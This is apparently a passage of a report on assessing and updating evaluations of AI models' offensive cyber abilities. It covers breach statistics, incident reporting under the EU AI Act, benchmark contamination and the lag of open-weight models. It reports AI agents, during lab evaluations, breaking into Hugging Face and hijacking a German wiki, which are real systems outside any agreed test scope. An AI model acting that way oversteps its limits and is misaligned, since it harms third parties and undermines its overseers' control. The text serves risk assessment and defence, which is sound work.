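Japan's figures are more precise, but the cause is less clear. Japanese companies must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the commission's count of 2,094 cases of unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. The monthly total stayed below 200 until July, but the commission received 830 reports in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts September's total at 303, so the daily rate rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October.

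Nippon.com says many of these breaches are commonly believed to be linked to AI tools, but it does not attribute this to any measurement by the commission. Part of the jump could have other causes. Many companies share the same cloud services, so one attack can produce many reports. If attackers break into an email platform with 150 business customers, for example, the commission may receive 150 reports of one break-in. *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) describes a private survey that found breaches through such outside suppliers were surging. The reporting deadline also runs from discovery, so some of October's reports may concern intrusions from months earlier that companies found only when news of other breaches made them look.

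The figures probably undercount breaches because they leave out financial and telecommunications firms. The widely quoted total of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, is too high because it counts many people more than once.

The jump is still some evidence that attackers have widely adopted AI. If such a jump is twice as likely when they have as when they have not, an assessor who gave wide adoption a 30% probability should raise it to 46%. If it is five times as likely, the assessor should raise it to 68%. To choose between those figures, the assessor would want to know how many of the 830 reports trace back to a shared supplier, when the intrusions happened, and in how many cases investigators found an AI tool.

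### Why tests and reports differ

Much of the difference comes from access to models. AISI tested the best closed models, while many of the attackers the NCSC describes were using cheap open ones. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027. Attackers who buy resold access may already have a leading model, but probably with its safeguards on, whereas AISI had switched them off.

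How much a model helps attackers also depends on the methods they already use. While stolen passwords still work, a gang that uses them to get into hospitals gains little from a model that can discover unknown flaws. It would gain more from a model that tries the same passwords on a thousand hospitals overnight. This is close to the NCSC's finding that AI first makes known methods easier to use.

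Habits can change quickly when a new tool clearly works. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can automate more easily than defenders. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal, and a mistaken repair can shut down the system they are trying to protect. An assessor should therefore be careful about using the slow spread of AI in ordinary businesses to predict how fast gangs will adopt it.

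Investigators also see a biased sample of attacks. If AI frameworks are noisy, the attacks that reach the NCSC will come disproportionately from people who run the frameworks carelessly. A skilled group that used a model only to find one unknown flaw, and then worked by hand, might leave no trace of AI. The finding that attackers exploited nothing new is therefore strong evidence about common attacks but much weaker evidence about rare, careful ones. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

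The test may also have overstated the model's ability, since Zero Energy had no security team watching. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, though defenders would probably be able to detect the attacks.

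Some incidents look like misuse but belong with the test results. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent had carried out an attack on it from start to finish. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that on 21 July OpenAI revealed its own agents had done it during an internal evaluation. An assessor who classified the case on 17 July would probably have recorded a landmark attack by a criminal group or a state. After OpenAI's disclosure, the case was evidence of what models can do to a real company, but not of what attackers choose to do with them. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials.

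### What silence proves

After AISI's result, many readers will ask whether attackers are already using such an ability without it being reported. The absence of reports is evidence that they aren't, and this evidence is stronger the more likely it is that reports would reveal such use.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that gangs are using Larch to disable hospitals' backups. In 100 such cases, gangs would be using it in 30. If reports would reveal the use 40% of the time, they would expose 12 of those 30 cases and miss 18. The 70 cases without any use would also produce no reports, assuming that nobody publishes a false one. Gangs would therefore be using Larch in 18 of the 88 cases without reports, so if no reports appear, the assessor should lower the estimate from 30% to about 20%.

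If reports would reveal the use only 5% of the time, they would miss 28.5 of the 30 cases. An absence of reports should then lower the assessor's belief only from 30% to 29%. In general, if p is the initial belief and d is the chance that reports would reveal the use, the belief when no reports appear should be p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The assessor can estimate d by multiplying the probabilities that an attack becomes known, that investigators then recognise AI's part in it, and that they publish this before the assessor writes. A ransomware attack on a hospital is hard to hide, because the gang demands money and patients notice. Suppose the three probabilities are 90%, 50% and 90%, which makes d about 40%. A spy who copies research data tries to avoid notice, so the probabilities might be 20%, 50% and 50%, which makes d only 5%. These figures are invented, but writing down such estimates forces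 the assessor to explain why a lack of reports should be strong evidence that attacks aren't happening.

RAND research cited by the think tank RUSI found that exploits for unknown software flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone discovered them privately. If the chance of losing an exploit is the same every year, an attacker has about a 7% chance of losing it in any six months. Six months without reports would then lower a 30% belief that an attacker has such an exploit to about 28.5%. The average is probably too long for 2026, when AI is helping defenders find flaws at record rates. A gang that uses an exploit on hundreds of companies will also lose it much sooner than a spy who uses it twice.

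The number of silent sources matters less than whether they are independent. Three sources, each with an independent 40% chance of noticing, would together lower the belief from 30% to about 8%. If all three relied on the same developer's data, their silence would lower it only to 20%, as a single source would. Positive reports can also be double-counted. The NCSC's 1 December warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) was a response to AISI's Zero Energy result, so treating it as further evidence of what the models can do would count the same test twice.

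The difference between 20% and 29% can decide what someone should do. Suppose a health service could spend $5 million on monitoring its hospitals' backups, which would prevent $20 million of damage if gangs were using Larch in this way and nothing otherwise. The monitoring is worth buying if the chance that gangs are doing so is above 25%. The health service should therefore buy it if reports would rarely reveal such attacks, since the chance is then 29%, and can reasonably wait if reports would reveal them 40% of the time, since the chance is then 20%.

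### Reconciling the two

An assessor who collects test results and news stories separately will be tempted to quote whichever suits the conclusion. It is safer to follow the same procedure for every dangerous ability:

1. Write down one claim that both kinds of evidence could support or undermine. "Gangs are using models as capable as Larch to disable hospital backups" is specific enough. "AI is making hacking worse" is not.
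2. Estimate how likely each source would be to reveal that use, before reading what the sources report. Someone who makes the estimate afterwards can easily explain away an unwelcome silence.
3. Trace each report to its original evidence, count reports with the same origin once, and note whether investigators observed the model at work or only inferred its involvement.
4. Check whether the tests and the reports concern the same model, safeguards and tools. If they don't, adjust for the difference before calling it a contradiction.
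5. Find the case in the table below, act on it, and record what evidence would move the claim to a different row.

| Did tests show the ability? | Have reports shown misuse? | Most likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The threat is current | Strengthen safeguards and warn defenders; use the real cases to correct the estimates of frequency and damage |
| Yes | No | Something is holding attackers back, or nobody has noticed them | Work out which barrier is holding and how long it will last; calculate what the silence proves; start on the defences that take longest |
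| No | Yes | The testers probably under-elicited the model | Obtain the attackers' tools and methods and repeat the test; treat the ability as real in the meantime |
| No | No | The risk is low, if the tests were thorough and reports would have revealed misuse | State both conditions in the assessment; look for cheap ways to improve whichever is weaker |

Developers should respond fastest when someone misuses an ability that the tests did not find, because the assessment may be wrong about other abilities too. Suppose a model called Larch failed all 40 tasks in which it had to disable backups, and its developer reported that it could not do so. Four months later, a security firm finds that a gang has disabled backups at two hospitals by running Larch in a publicly available attack framework. The developer should repeat the 40 tasks with Larch in that framework. If Larch now solves 11, the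 scaffold used in the original tests was inadequate, and every other negative result that relied on it is in doubt.

If Larch still solves none of the tasks, the developer should consider other explanations. A person may have done the difficult part, or the gang may have used a different model for it. The firm may have misidentified the model. The tasks may have been harder than breaking into the real hospitals, where a forgotten administrator password could have been enough. If a person and Larch together did what Larch could not do alone, the developer needs an uplift trial, because its test measured only what the model can do by itself.

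The autumn's evidence fits more than one row, depending on the claim. Tests and reports both support the claim that attackers use AI to find and exploit known weaknesses more cheaply, so defenders should act on it now. The evidence is mixed for the claim that attackers use AI to take over hardened networks through original research. Tests show that AI can do this on an unwatched network, but the NCSC's reports describe nothing like it. The assessor then has to ask which barrier explains the difference. If attackers lack access to capable models, that barrier will weaken as open models improve, and the assessor can estimate roughly when. If attackers are keeping to familiar methods out of habit, that could last for years or end after one gang's success. If such attacks are happening but going undetected, the lack of reports doesn't mean defenders are protected.

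### Acting on tests or on observed harm

People who give most weight to capability tests argue that observed harm arrives too late. A model first took over AISI's weakly defended test network in April 2026. On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk in the coming months, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The rise that the NCSC later reported began in September. An organisation that started work in April had about five months to prepare, while one that waited for the November announcement had none. The argument is stronger for biological weapons, because the first observed case could be a catastrophe.

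The order of events does not prove that the tests predicted the attacks. The attackers seem to have relied largely on cheap open models and existing frameworks rather than the model that AISI had tested in April. They exploited weaknesses that took no exceptional ability to exploit. An organisation that read the April result as a warning about sophisticated attacks might have bought the wrong defences.

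People who give most weight to observed harm argue that an ability only causes harm when people adopt it, and that attackers who already have a method that works may be slow to switch. Defenders also have limited money. At large organisations, 88% of incidents begin in four well-known ways, so a hospital that spends its budget on exotic threats may leave the common entry points open. Most evaluations provide little evidence about which methods attackers use. The British research centre CREST cites figures showing that 85.6% of evaluations of generative AI focus on the models' capabilities, 5.3% on how people interact with them and 9.1% on wider effects on society. CREST wants assessments to draw more on intelligence about attackers, including their preferences and how readily they adopt new technology.

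The two sides would often give a hospital the same advice. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch the rest within hours and keep tested backups. These measures also stop the familiar attacks described in the annual review. The two sides disagree mainly about urgency and about defences that would be useful only against the newer ability.

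A sensible way to decide whether to act on test results or wait for reports of real attacks is to compare how long a defence takes to build with how much warning the reports would give. A developer can close an account or tighten a filter within a day, so it can often wait for evidence of misuse and avoid inconveniencing honest customers. A hospital may need 18 months to replace an old records system. If reports would give it only three months' warning, it has to start based on test results or accept that the replacement will come too late. When two repairs are equally quick, observed harm is the better guide to which should come first.

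### Duties to report incidents

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make a lack of reported attacks better evidence that few are happening, because real misuse would be more likely to come to light. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI. California has since added one in Senate Bill 53.

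The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of what people use them for. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that providers of these models must notify the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. According to Agent Liability EU, an online guide, the Act counts an incident as serious if it involves death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

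Under the ninth commitment of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, providers track and document relevant information about serious incidents throughout the model's life, report it without undue delay and take corrective action. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). The code is voluntary (law firm act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the AI Act.

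Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also notes that the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems but not these powers. The unit that enforces the rules for the most advanced models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

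Incidents in 2026 exposed several gaps in these duties, one of which concerns incidents without clear harm. OpenAI filed a report with the EU about agents that had hijacked a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the code sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nothing had been stolen and no measurable harm had been demonstrated, so it was unclear which deadline applied, if any. Such near misses are among the most useful incidents for an assessor, because they reveal what a model will do before anyone is harmed.

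Another gap concerns unreleased models. The duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act begin when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident anyway. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. An incident that involved only an unreleased model would be harder to bring under the Act, even though such models may be a company's most capable.

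The duty to report also falls on providers, who can report only the attacks they know about. When a gang downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the provider may never learn of the attack. The victim will know that someone broke in, but may not know that a model was involved. To count such cases, an assessor needs the victim's investigators to record which tools they found. The provider also needs that record so that it can test its model with the same tools.

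## Keeping the assessment current

An incident report can show that an assessment is out of date, but only after someone has been attacked. Assessors can often find out sooner because they know in advance most of what makes a finding outdated.

A finding that a model can do something stays true longer than a finding that it can't. If Larch broke into the simulated hospital in January, anyone who still has that version can make it do so in December. But if it failed, someone may have built a scaffold by June that lets it succeed, or a rival may have released a model that succeeds without one. Findings that a safeguard works can go out of date in the same way, since a filter may have stopped every jailbreak known in January, but people keep inventing new ones. An assessor with one week for updates should therefore use it to recheck the claims that something cannot happen.

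### How far behind published research is

Assessors often rely on academic studies for questions they cannot test themselves, such as how well models diagnose patients. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in such studies trail the best ones. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 results, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or coding.

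Researchers measured how far the models tested in papers lagged behind the best ones publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one number. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Across the 12,668 papers for which they could make the comparison, the median gap was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are a major version and a model tier apart.

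The gap also grew by about 4 points a year (95% confidence interval 3.75 to 4.45). This could happen even if researchers did not become slower. If every team tests a model that is eight months behind the best, the gap is 6.7 points when the best score rises by 10 points a year and 13.3 points when it rises by 20. Gringras and Salahshoor mention publication delays and lack of access as possible causes but do not claim to know which matter most.

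Some papers lag because they test an old model. Others test a cheaper version, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. Many also fail to report settings that can change the result. Among full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether the researchers had switched it on. Small shortfalls can add up. In one of the paper's illustrations, nine settings that each retain 90% of a model's ability together leave only 39% of it, although this wrongly assumes that the settings are independent.

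The headline gap depends heavily on estimated test dates. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of their tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for most of the others. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was just 3.52 points. Researchers who record their dates may also choose newer models, or the estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap. The papers still lag when all the estimated dates are excluded, so an assessor can be more confident that papers lag than about how far they lag.

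People who read only the abstracts would often miss the problem. After a statistical correction, Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about "AI" in general rather than the model tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). A study might find that GPT-4o mini, with no tools and one plain prompt, diagnoses patients badly. If the abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis, a health ministry may plan for technology that its doctors stopped using two years earlier.

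Gringras and Salahshoor caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any of the studies, so they do not know which conclusions would change. A newer model might fail at the same diagnoses. They also used a language model to read the papers, and checked its work mainly against other language models because they lacked the resources for a human panel to review so many papers.

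Developers usually run dangerous-capability evaluations on new models before release. Most of these papers report other kinds of research, and a developer's impact assessment may still depend on older studies. For instance, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues appeared in 2026 but used models from mid-2025, so an assessor who cites it should give the models' date beside the result.

### Better scaffolds and lower prices

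Even if Larch's weights never change, people may learn to get better results from it. AISI tracked this on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks. In late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a basic scaffold. New models in a basic scaffold generally did not match the previous generation's best agent. A tester who ran a new model that way could have reported a lower score than outsiders were already getting from an older model. The difference has since narrowed, but AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy.

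Giving a model more tokens can have the same effect as months of progress. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that the length of task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the gain from the extra tokens equals about ten months of progress.

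Falling prices put such budgets within reach of more attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares the cost of running two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. The gang with $20,000 could pay for 1,600 such tasks with the first model and about 71,000 with the second. A threat model that gives the gang's budget only in dollars will understate what the gang can do within a year. The saving does not extend to every attack, since V4-Pro did worse on AISI's long simulated network attack than an older, less capable Claude model.

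Developers can also change a model without changing its name. After reporting on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version was the first model to complete a simulated network called Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A reader who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" could not have told which results applied.

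### Open-weight models catching up

The developer of a closed model can tighten its filters or ban a customer, so an assessor may conclude that the public has some protection from a dangerous ability while only closed models have it. That conclusion no longer holds once an open-weight model has the same ability, because nobody can withdraw the copies that people have downloaded.

AISI's July 2026 estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks rests on two comparisons. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had few of them. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so the true lag may have been slightly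 shorter.

Other measurements are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3 scored as well on an index of cyber benchmarks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Lyptus found a lag of about 5.7 months. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general abilities has averaged four months since January 2026. None of these figures applies directly to biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

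AISI cautioned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) partly answers this question. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held, while the models that anyone could download had become more capable.

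Suppose Larch, a closed model, is released in March and matches the best models available at the time. Its developer should expect an open-weight equivalent between July and October, so any conclusion that depends on restricting access should expire in July. Once criminals can download an equivalent for free, banning them from Larch prevents much less harm than it did in March, but the ban still inconveniences any honest customers the developer mistakes for criminals.

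### Tests that models outgrow

AISI's short hacking tasks are nearly too easy to measure what the best models can do. Only six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within that limit, and solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. With no limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

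Scores can also rise because models have seen the answers. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 flaws found after 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. When AISI and its American counterpart used it in July 2026, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% by 1 September.

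OpenAI worried about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or material that helps answer them. So it built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had come to light more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on this newer version, as noze reported.

The drop from 100% to 39% may reflect differences in difficulty and scoring as well as contamination. ExploitBench measures how far the model progresses, whereas OpenAI reports results on its new version as rates of "arbitrary code-execution", which means getting the browser to run whatever the attacker wants. If the new version gives no credit for partial progress, some of the drop comes from stricter scoring. There are also only 20 flaws, so going from never solving one to always solving it would raise Astra's score by five percentage points.

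The lower score is nevertheless more useful to an assessor, because a better successor to Astra could score above 39% but could not beat a perfect score. Still, the 39% should not reassure anyone. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and one of its attacks used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's new version will also go out of date, because the training data of a model trained in 2027 may include descriptions of the flaws from summer 2026. Testers who replace their tasks regularly should run at least one older model on both the old and the new set. If Larch's predecessor scores 60% on the old tasks and 30% on the new ones, a score of 45% for Larch on the new tasks is an improvement. Without the predecessor's score on the new tasks, a reader might compare Larch's 45% with the earlier 60% and conclude that performance had declined.

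### The agencies' warnings about old risk analyses

Hospitals and companies that have never tested a model have the same problem, because their security plans depend on assumptions about what attackers can do. In a joint statement of 22 June 2026, published by the NSA, the Five Eyes agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". On 1 December, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised, according to KBY Technologies, that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date and that organisations may need to review risks they once accepted as manageable.

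Accepted risks deserve attention because nobody is working on them. Suppose that in 2025 a hospital left an old computer connected to its network because breaking into it would have taken an expert three weeks, and the hospital thought no gang would bother. If a model can now do the work overnight for less than the price of a train ticket, that reason no longer holds. Without repeating its whole analysis, the hospital can go through its list of accepted risks and reopen those it accepted because attackers lacked skill, time or money. A risk it accepted because it keeps tested backups offline can probably stay on the list.

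The end of 2025 is only a rough cutoff. An analysis from March 2026 also predates the first model to take over AISI's small test network, so it could not reflect that result.

### Recording the test and choosing triggers

To tell whether a finding is out of date, people need to know exactly what the testers did. Testers should record the exact model version, the dates of the first and last runs, and whether any reasoning mode was on. They should also record the scaffold and tools, the token limit, the number of attempts, the cost per attempt, and which safeguards were active. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for published studies that includes many of these details.

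The assessor then writes beside each conclusion which events would call it into question and what to do if one occurs. Larch's developer might choose the following triggers.

| What changes | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Any further training, new tool or new checkpoint | Repeat the tests before anyone uses the new version |
| Scaffolds | A public scaffold adds five points on a small fixed sample of tasks | Repeat the failed tasks with that scaffold |
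| Prices | The cost of an attempt halves | Recalculate how many attempts the gang can afford |
| Open-weight models | One of them matches Larch on the sample | Withdraw conclusions that depend on restricting access |
| The test | Larch or a rival scores above 80% | Add harder or more recent tasks |
| Attackers | A credible report of misuse that the tests did not predict | Obtain the attackers' tools and test with them |
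| The trend | A new estimate of the pace of progress | Recalculate the expiry date |

The numbers in the table are invented. A developer should set its own before it sees any results, when it has less reason to make them conveniently high. It also needs a named person to check the triggers every month, since the safety team could otherwise miss a new scaffold posted on a public website. The monthly check can consist of short, cheap runs. If they show no change, the developer can leave the full set of tests for later.

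### Calculating an expiry date

Some changes accumulate without any single event that would trigger a reassessment, so an assessment also needs an expiry date. An assessor can estimate this date from the pace of progress if they measure the current and dangerous levels of capability in the same unit. For hacking, they can use AISI's measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

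In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate in November 2025 had been 8 months. If the current level is L and it doubles every d months, then after t months it will be L × 2^(t/d). The assessor sets this equal to the threshold T and solves for t:

t = d × log2(T / L)

Suppose that Larch is the best model available and can complete two-hour tasks, and that its developer has set a threshold at eight hours. The level has to double twice to reach the threshold, which takes 16 months at the older rate and 9.4 months at the newer one. The table shows how these times change if Larch's true level is higher than two hours.

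| Current level | Months to an eight-hour threshold, doubling every 8 months | Months to the threshold, doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 16.0 | 9.4 |
| 4 hours | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 hours | 3.3 | 2.0 |

A mistake about the current level can matter more than a mistake about the trend. If testers under-elicited Larch and recorded two hours when a realistic attacker could get six, they would expect it to take more than nine months to reach the threshold at the newer rate, when it would take only two months. The token limit has to be the same for the level and the threshold, and the attacker should be able to afford it. AISI measured 60% steeper progress at a higher token limit, which would also shorten a doubling time by more than a third.

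The assessment should expire before models reach the threshold, because the developer needs time to retest and add protection. If that takes three months, an assessment dated 1 January 2027 should expire in mid-July 2027 at the newer rate, or in February 2028 at the older one. The newer rate seems the better choice because it is close to the 4.2 months that METR's results imply for software tasks and the 5.7 months that Lyptus found for hacking. If it proves too fast, the developer will only have retested earlier than necessary.

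The trend describes the best models available at each moment, so October is an estimate of when some model will be able to complete eight-hour tasks. That model may be Larch's successor or a rival's model rather than Larch itself. A hospital worried about models anyone can download can add the open-weight lag. If the best closed model crosses the eight-hour threshold after 9.4 months and open models follow four to seven months later, the hospital has about 13 to 16 months.

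### Why sudden jumps defeat the formula

The formula spreads progress evenly over time, but models arrive one at a time and some are much better than the last. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on an index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks. If the model after Larch were equally far ahead, the ability that the developer expected in 9.4 months would arrive in 2.4 months, when the assessment would still be in force for another four months.

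Re-estimating the trend does not solve this, because a jump enters the data only after it has happened. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded AISI's 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. No single earlier model determined the estimate, since leaving any one out moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this stability is very little evidence of how the next model will perform, and AISI warns that the curve is not a prediction.

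The formula doesn't work when a model has never succeeded at a test, because doubling zero still gives zero. An assessor who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in AISI's Zero Energy test could not have used it to predict the Astra models' success. Counting how many stages of an attack the model completes can help, because partial progress may show up before the first success. An assessor also cannot use AISI's set of short tasks to tell when models pass a 20-hour threshold, because the longest task in it takes 12 hours.

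The expiry date is therefore the latest time to redo the assessment. If a new model does unexpectedly well, the assessment should expire immediately, however many months remain.

### When the EU's code requires an update

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models turns several of these triggers into commitments. Under Measure 7.6, a provider that has signed the code must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. The provider must state in the original report which conditions would undermine that case, and must update the report if one of them occurs.

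The measure gives other examples. The model's abilities or tendencies may have changed materially through further training, new tools or more computing power during use. People may have started to use it in very different ways or to build it into different systems. This model or a similar one may have been involved in a serious incident or a near miss. Researchers may have developed much better evaluation methods, or found that the original tests did not represent the real world. Including near misses is useful because the code's deadlines for reporting incidents do not clearly cover them.

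The provider must complete the update within a reasonable time after it learns of the grounds for it. If the provider is deliberately changing a model on the market, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. Each update includes a record of what changed and why, with a version number and a date.

The provider also sends the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update for a model if the model's abilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the code's criteria for being at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed.

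Six months is a long time at the current pace of progress. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4-fold between reports. The exception for unchanged models could also leave an assessment out of date. Larch's developer might skip a report because it has not changed the weights, even though outsiders have built a scaffold that makes Larch far better at hacking. The exception applies only to the six-monthly report, so the developer would still have to update its assessment if it learned that the scaffold had undermined its case. But it would have to monitor for such changes to find out.

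### Retesting often or leaving a wider margin

A developer can guard against progress between tests by testing more often or by adding protection while the model is still well below the threshold. If tests are m months apart and the model's level doubles every d months, the level can grow by a factor of 2^(m/d) before the next test. The developer should therefore add protection once the level reaches the threshold divided by that factor. The table applies this rule to the eight-hour threshold with a doubling time of 4.7 months. The last column also allows for a jump worth seven months of progress, as large as the one Epoch AI measured for Mythos Preview.

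| Time between tests | Level at which to add protection, for steady progress | Level at which to add protection, allowing for a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.9 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 3 months | 5.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 6 months | 3.3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 12 months | 1.4 hours | 0.5 hours |

If progress is steady, frequent testing lets a developer wait much longer before restricting its customers. A developer that tests once a year has to restrict them when a model reaches 1.4 hours, while one that tests every three months can wait until 5.1 hours. Moving from quarterly to monthly tests adds rather less.

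Margins burden honest users. OpenAI expected that the extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending their own systems. It also gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. A developer that imposes such restrictions on a model far below the threshold may push security teams towards a rival's model with weaker safeguards.

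Repeating existing tests is cheap. AISI's full set has about 100 hacking tasks, so five runs of each would cost about $5,000 at $10 a run. Building new tests takes far more work. AISI spent five months building one test, Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. If the same few specialists have to repeat old tests every month, they will have less time to build the harder ones needed to assess the next model.

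With quarterly tests and an allowance for a jump, Larch's developer would already have to restrict a model at two hours. But a developer knows when it has trained a new model, so it can test each version before anyone uses it, including its own staff. It then needs the wide margin only for surprises from outside, such as a much better public scaffold. A hospital or a regulator may get no warning of a rival company's next release, so a wide margin is often its only option. It can make that margin less expensive by choosing defences that would be worth having anyway, such as faster patching.

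Biology assessments are harder to keep current because the most informative test is also the slowest. The laboratory trial of novices took eight weeks and 153 participants, so no developer could repeat it for every checkpoint. It would make more sense to run written tests on each version, repeat the trial perhaps once a year, and apply the stronger protections early. Anthropic did something similar when it was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed a threshold and protected the model as though it had. Some biologists will get less help than a more exact test would have allowed, but that seems acceptable when the alternative is to find out from an attack that a model has crossed the threshold.

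## Reporting the assessment and having it checked

Even if a developer tests a model thoroughly, estimates the harm carefully and keeps the findings current, readers may have no good reason to believe the result. How much they can check depends on what the testers disclose and whether anyone independent has seen the rest.

### What an outsider needs to know

Suppose Larch's developer publishes only one sentence, saying that Larch cannot disable a hospital's backups. A health ministry has no way to examine that claim.

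Suppose the developer publishes a longer account. From 3 to 14 March, testers tried Larch 2.1 on 40 tasks that required disabling backups. They had trained this copy not to refuse and switched off the filters. Larch had a command line and a standard set of hacking tools, but no internet access. It made five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all 200 attempts failed. A rebuilt scaffold and a round of fine-tuning did not help. Two professional hackers solved 31 of the same 40 tasks. The developer concludes, at 95% confidence, that Larch would solve at most about 7% of similar tasks in these conditions, and that a gang with no experts of its own is unlikely to succeed before July.

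The ministry can now challenge the assessment. For example, it might ask the developer to repeat the tests with a local copy of common attack software, because a real gang has internet access. It can also see that most of the tasks were possible, because people solved them, and it knows when to stop relying on the conclusion.

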